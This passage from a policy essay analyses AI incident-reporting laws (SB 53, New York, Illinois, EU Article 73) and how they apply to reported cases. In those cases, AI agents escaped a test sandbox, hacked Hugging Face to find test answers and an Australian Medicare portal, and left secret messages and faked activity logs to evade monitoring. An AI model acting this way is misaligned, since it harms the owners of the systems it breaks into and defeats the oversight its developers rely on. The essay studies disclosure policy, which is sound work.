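The dates in the last column are the latest permitted. Article 73 requires the provider to report immediately once it thinks the system probably caused the harm, which would be soon after 13 March. If the faulty tool is still running, the three state laws require the developer to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering the danger.

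The New York and Illinois deadlines leave less room for delay than California's. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours run from when the developer has the facts, whether or not a committee has met. Under California's law, a lawyer could argue that a developer hasn't "discovered" a critical safety incident until someone has classified it as one. None of the three laws specifies whose knowledge counts as the company's, but the Irish decision on Twitter suggests that a regulator might count from when an engineer knew.

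If the engineer finds the false entries before anyone is hurt, Article 73 does not apply, because no serious incident has happened. The state laws apply only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of a catastrophe, and a lawyer could argue either way in a case about a city's traffic lights. The developer may therefore not have to tell anyone, even though it knows that its model deceived its monitoring system.

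### What should make these reports late

Many small firms were late to comply with the GDPR because they had not heard of it, and some importers did not seek tariff relief because applying cost too much. Neither cause should matter much to frontier developers. A report to California needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Developers file it through a confidential portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

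Unclear thresholds should cause more trouble. To report under the fourth category, a developer has to decide whether its model was deceptive and whether the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Arnold and Llerena object that a company often can't know this until it has investigated, though reports are meant to bring out such information.

Slow escalation is the next likely cause. Researchers at these companies often see models behave oddly, and somebody has to separate the reportable cases from the rest. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared companies' disclosures and recorded that OpenAI had formal incident plans, with escalation thresholds and on-call staff. It found no information on a serious-incident reporting framework at Google DeepMind, which may have an unpublished one. SB 53 requires large developers to let risk staff raise concerns anonymously, so those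 staff have a way around a slow manager. But a developer need only pass those concerns to its directors once a quarter, which is far slower than a 15-day deadline.

Legal exposure should matter too, though the fines are small. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company that California can fine. The reporting form is a bigger problem, because the developer has to write down why the incident qualifies. In the fourth category, it has to state that its model deceived it and that the risk of catastrophe has increased. Cal OES can pass the report to the federal government, and a company whose agents have broken into someone else's computers may also face claims over the break-in. SB 53 exempts the report from public records requests but does not protect the company from the consequences of what it admits there.

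Illinois will provide the best test of these predictions. From January 2028, large developers there must hire independent auditors every year, according to Greenberg Traurig, and publish a redacted version of each report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor could compare the incidents staff recorded internally with those the company reported. The prediction would be wrong if the files showed that staff usually failed to report because they did not know about the duty or got the form wrong. It would also be wrong if developers reported doubtful cases freely, which would show up as a steady number of harmless deceptions in the states' summaries.

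The prediction also depends on the duties staying with a few rich companies. As computing power gets cheaper, smaller firms will cross the 10²⁶ threshold, and some may not notice. The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition, and consider whether a company can tell before training a model that the law will cover it.

### Whether the Hugging Face attack was reportable

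On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped from their isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

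Nobody was hurt, so only the deception category could apply. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion may not apply, and their reading fits the text better. The law excludes only tests "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking in a sealed environment, not to see whether the models would deceive it.

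The two lawyers were less sure that the models had deceived OpenAI at all, because in July nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide. Later evidence suggests they had. OpenAI staff told a security conference in August that the models had worked together through message boards, Fortune (2026) reported. Late that month, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, another research group, published an investigation. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

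By then Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state agency Cal OES, had already told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". He may still be right, because the attack did little damage and Arnold and Llerena consider catastrophic risk the hardest condition to satisfy. But about 700 agents joined an attack that nobody had asked for, which may have raised the risk of a catastrophe.

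If a state official, a broadcaster and two lawyers can read the same sentence differently, a developer's lawyers will have little trouble justifying silence.

The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, arguably covers such an attack, since coverage does not require deception or injury. But the AI Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, and one of the models involved was unreleased.

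The date when OpenAI discovered the problem is also unclear. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before the company connected it to OpenAI's testing. If discovery means making that connection, OpenAI probably went public well within California's 15-day deadline. But OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, about two months before it went public.

### From a June breach to a September notice

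The best-documented case is the breach of an Australian government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending, and the agent hacked into the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) built a timeline from nearly 100 pages of emails and texts that the government gave to parliament.

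| Date (2026, Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |
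| By 24 September | The breach is public | 97 |

(EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) gives the prime minister's date for the breach as 18 June, which it still was in California.)

ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI took too long to reveal the breach. Nothing in the timeline shows that OpenAI missed a legal deadline. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information, and nobody was injured, so the case probably falls outside SB 53. Even if the law had required a report, it would have gone to California. SB 53 lets officials pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, and federal and state agencies, but it does not mention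 foreign governments. Australia has no dedicated AI safety law yet, though its government wants to introduce one in 2027.

About two thirds of the 83 days between the breach and the notice had passed by the time OpenAI is known to have found the breach, through a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August would have required a notice by 15 August, 57 days after the breach, and California's 15-day deadline would have required one by 27 August. Even the strictest deadline would have cut the wait by less than a third. The prediction that thresholds, escalation and legal exposure matter most is therefore at best half right here, because detection mattered more.

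The other 29 days fit the prediction better. OpenAI had recorded the incident, and its email was short. The company may have spent the time checking the facts, consulting lawyers or working through other cases from the same review, but the documents don't show which. The government was also slow. OpenAI wrote to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where the email sat unread for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of it only nine days after it arrived.

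Other cases took time to come out. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Mission Local found that SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic and Meta cases that were public when its article ran.

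### Filings and enforcement so far

Nobody outside the government can say how many incidents, if any, companies have reported to California. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and Cal OES does not have to publish a summary until 2027, when it must start sending anonymized totals to the legislature and the governor each year. New York's first summary is not due until 2028.

Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, so those on the default schedule should have sent about three by now. These summaries are confidential too. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

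The first public accusation of breaking SB 53 concerned a company's safety plan. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing state law but did not say whether it would investigate.

After the Hugging Face attack, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation. Neither case seems to have led to a fine under SB 53. If Cal OES is right that the attack was not reportable, Bonta cannot fine OpenAI for failing to report it, but he could still investigate whether the company followed its own safety framework or made misleading statements about risk.

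### Publishing instead of reporting

So far the public has learned much more from what companies chose to publish than from SB 53. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack was fuller than the short statement California would have required, and it let METR and Redwood investigate. Researchers at rival companies and universities could ask what had gone wrong because the account was public, unlike a confidential filing.

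However, a company decides what to publish and when. OpenAI disclosed that its models were involved only after Hugging Face had announced the break-in, and we can't know whether it would have done so otherwise. It also limited the investigators to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards worked or how it handled the incident. It was Reuters that linked OpenAI to another case, in which agents hijacked a German website in May.

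Voluntary disclosure also puts companies at a disadvantage because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, those that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. As of KQED's July article, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped their test environments. Other developers may have had no such incidents, missed them or not disclosed them, and outsiders can't tell which.

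OpenAI now supports compulsory rules. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It had a commercial reason as well as a public one, since a stricter law would force its competitors to disclose too. That effect is a good argument for the law, whatever OpenAI's motive.

### Near misses and the lesson from aviation

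*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes "near misses", events that could have caused harm but did not, in its definition of incidents. The state laws leave out nearly all of them. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report stolen models and loss of control even when nobody is hurt, along with unexpected behaviour that shows dangerous abilities or weak security. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, also wants California to make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

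Aviation shows why near misses matter. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier a United crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system passed the warning on to TWA's pilots.

In 1976 NASA began collecting confidential reports on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though the FAA can still record the violation. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. Crimes and accidents get no protection. Pilots have a strong reason to meet this procedural window because they lose the protection if they miss it.

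The same protection could change whether an AI company reports an incident. Suppose a developer finds that an agent briefly reached the open internet and did no damage. It thinks a report has a 10% chance of leading to an investigation or lawsuit that costs $5 million, an average cost of $500,000. If it says nothing, there is a 5% chance that the incident comes out anyway and costs $6 million, because hiding it looks bad. Silence therefore costs $300,000 on average, less than reporting. If legal protection cut the chance of an investigation or lawsuit from 10% to 3%, reporting would cost $150,000 on average, less than silence.

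The comparison with aviation is weaker in two ways. First, NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but an anonymous report that a model had attacked a large AI platform in July 2026 would identify its author to anyone who reads the news. AI companies would therefore have to rely more on legal protection than on anonymity. Second, pilots' mistakes mostly endanger the pilots too, whereas an AI company's experiments can harm people who have no connection with it. Legal protection should not stop Hugging Face or Services Australia from claiming compensation for damage, but it could reasonably cover fines for the reported mistake if the company had not been reckless and reported on time.

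A duty to report every near miss at once would overwhelm companies and regulators, since a single company reviews billions of runs. Arnold and Llerena suggest quick reports only for the most severe incidents and periodic ones for many others, possibly with companies' reports combined and anonymized. A quarterly list covering April to June would have missed the Medicare breach, because OpenAI had not yet found it. The next list would have been due after September, later than the email OpenAI sent. Periodic reports would help regulators learn from near misses, but the rules would still need to separately require a developer to tell the organization whose computers its model had entered.

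New York could try near-miss reporting first. Its law lets the new office consider additional reporting requirements, although a developer might argue that the legislature did not intend them to cover near misses. In California, the legislature would have to change the definition of an incident itself. A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom told Mission Local that lawmakers had designed SB 53 "to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but the annual review written into the law covers which models and companies count as frontier, not what counts as an incident.
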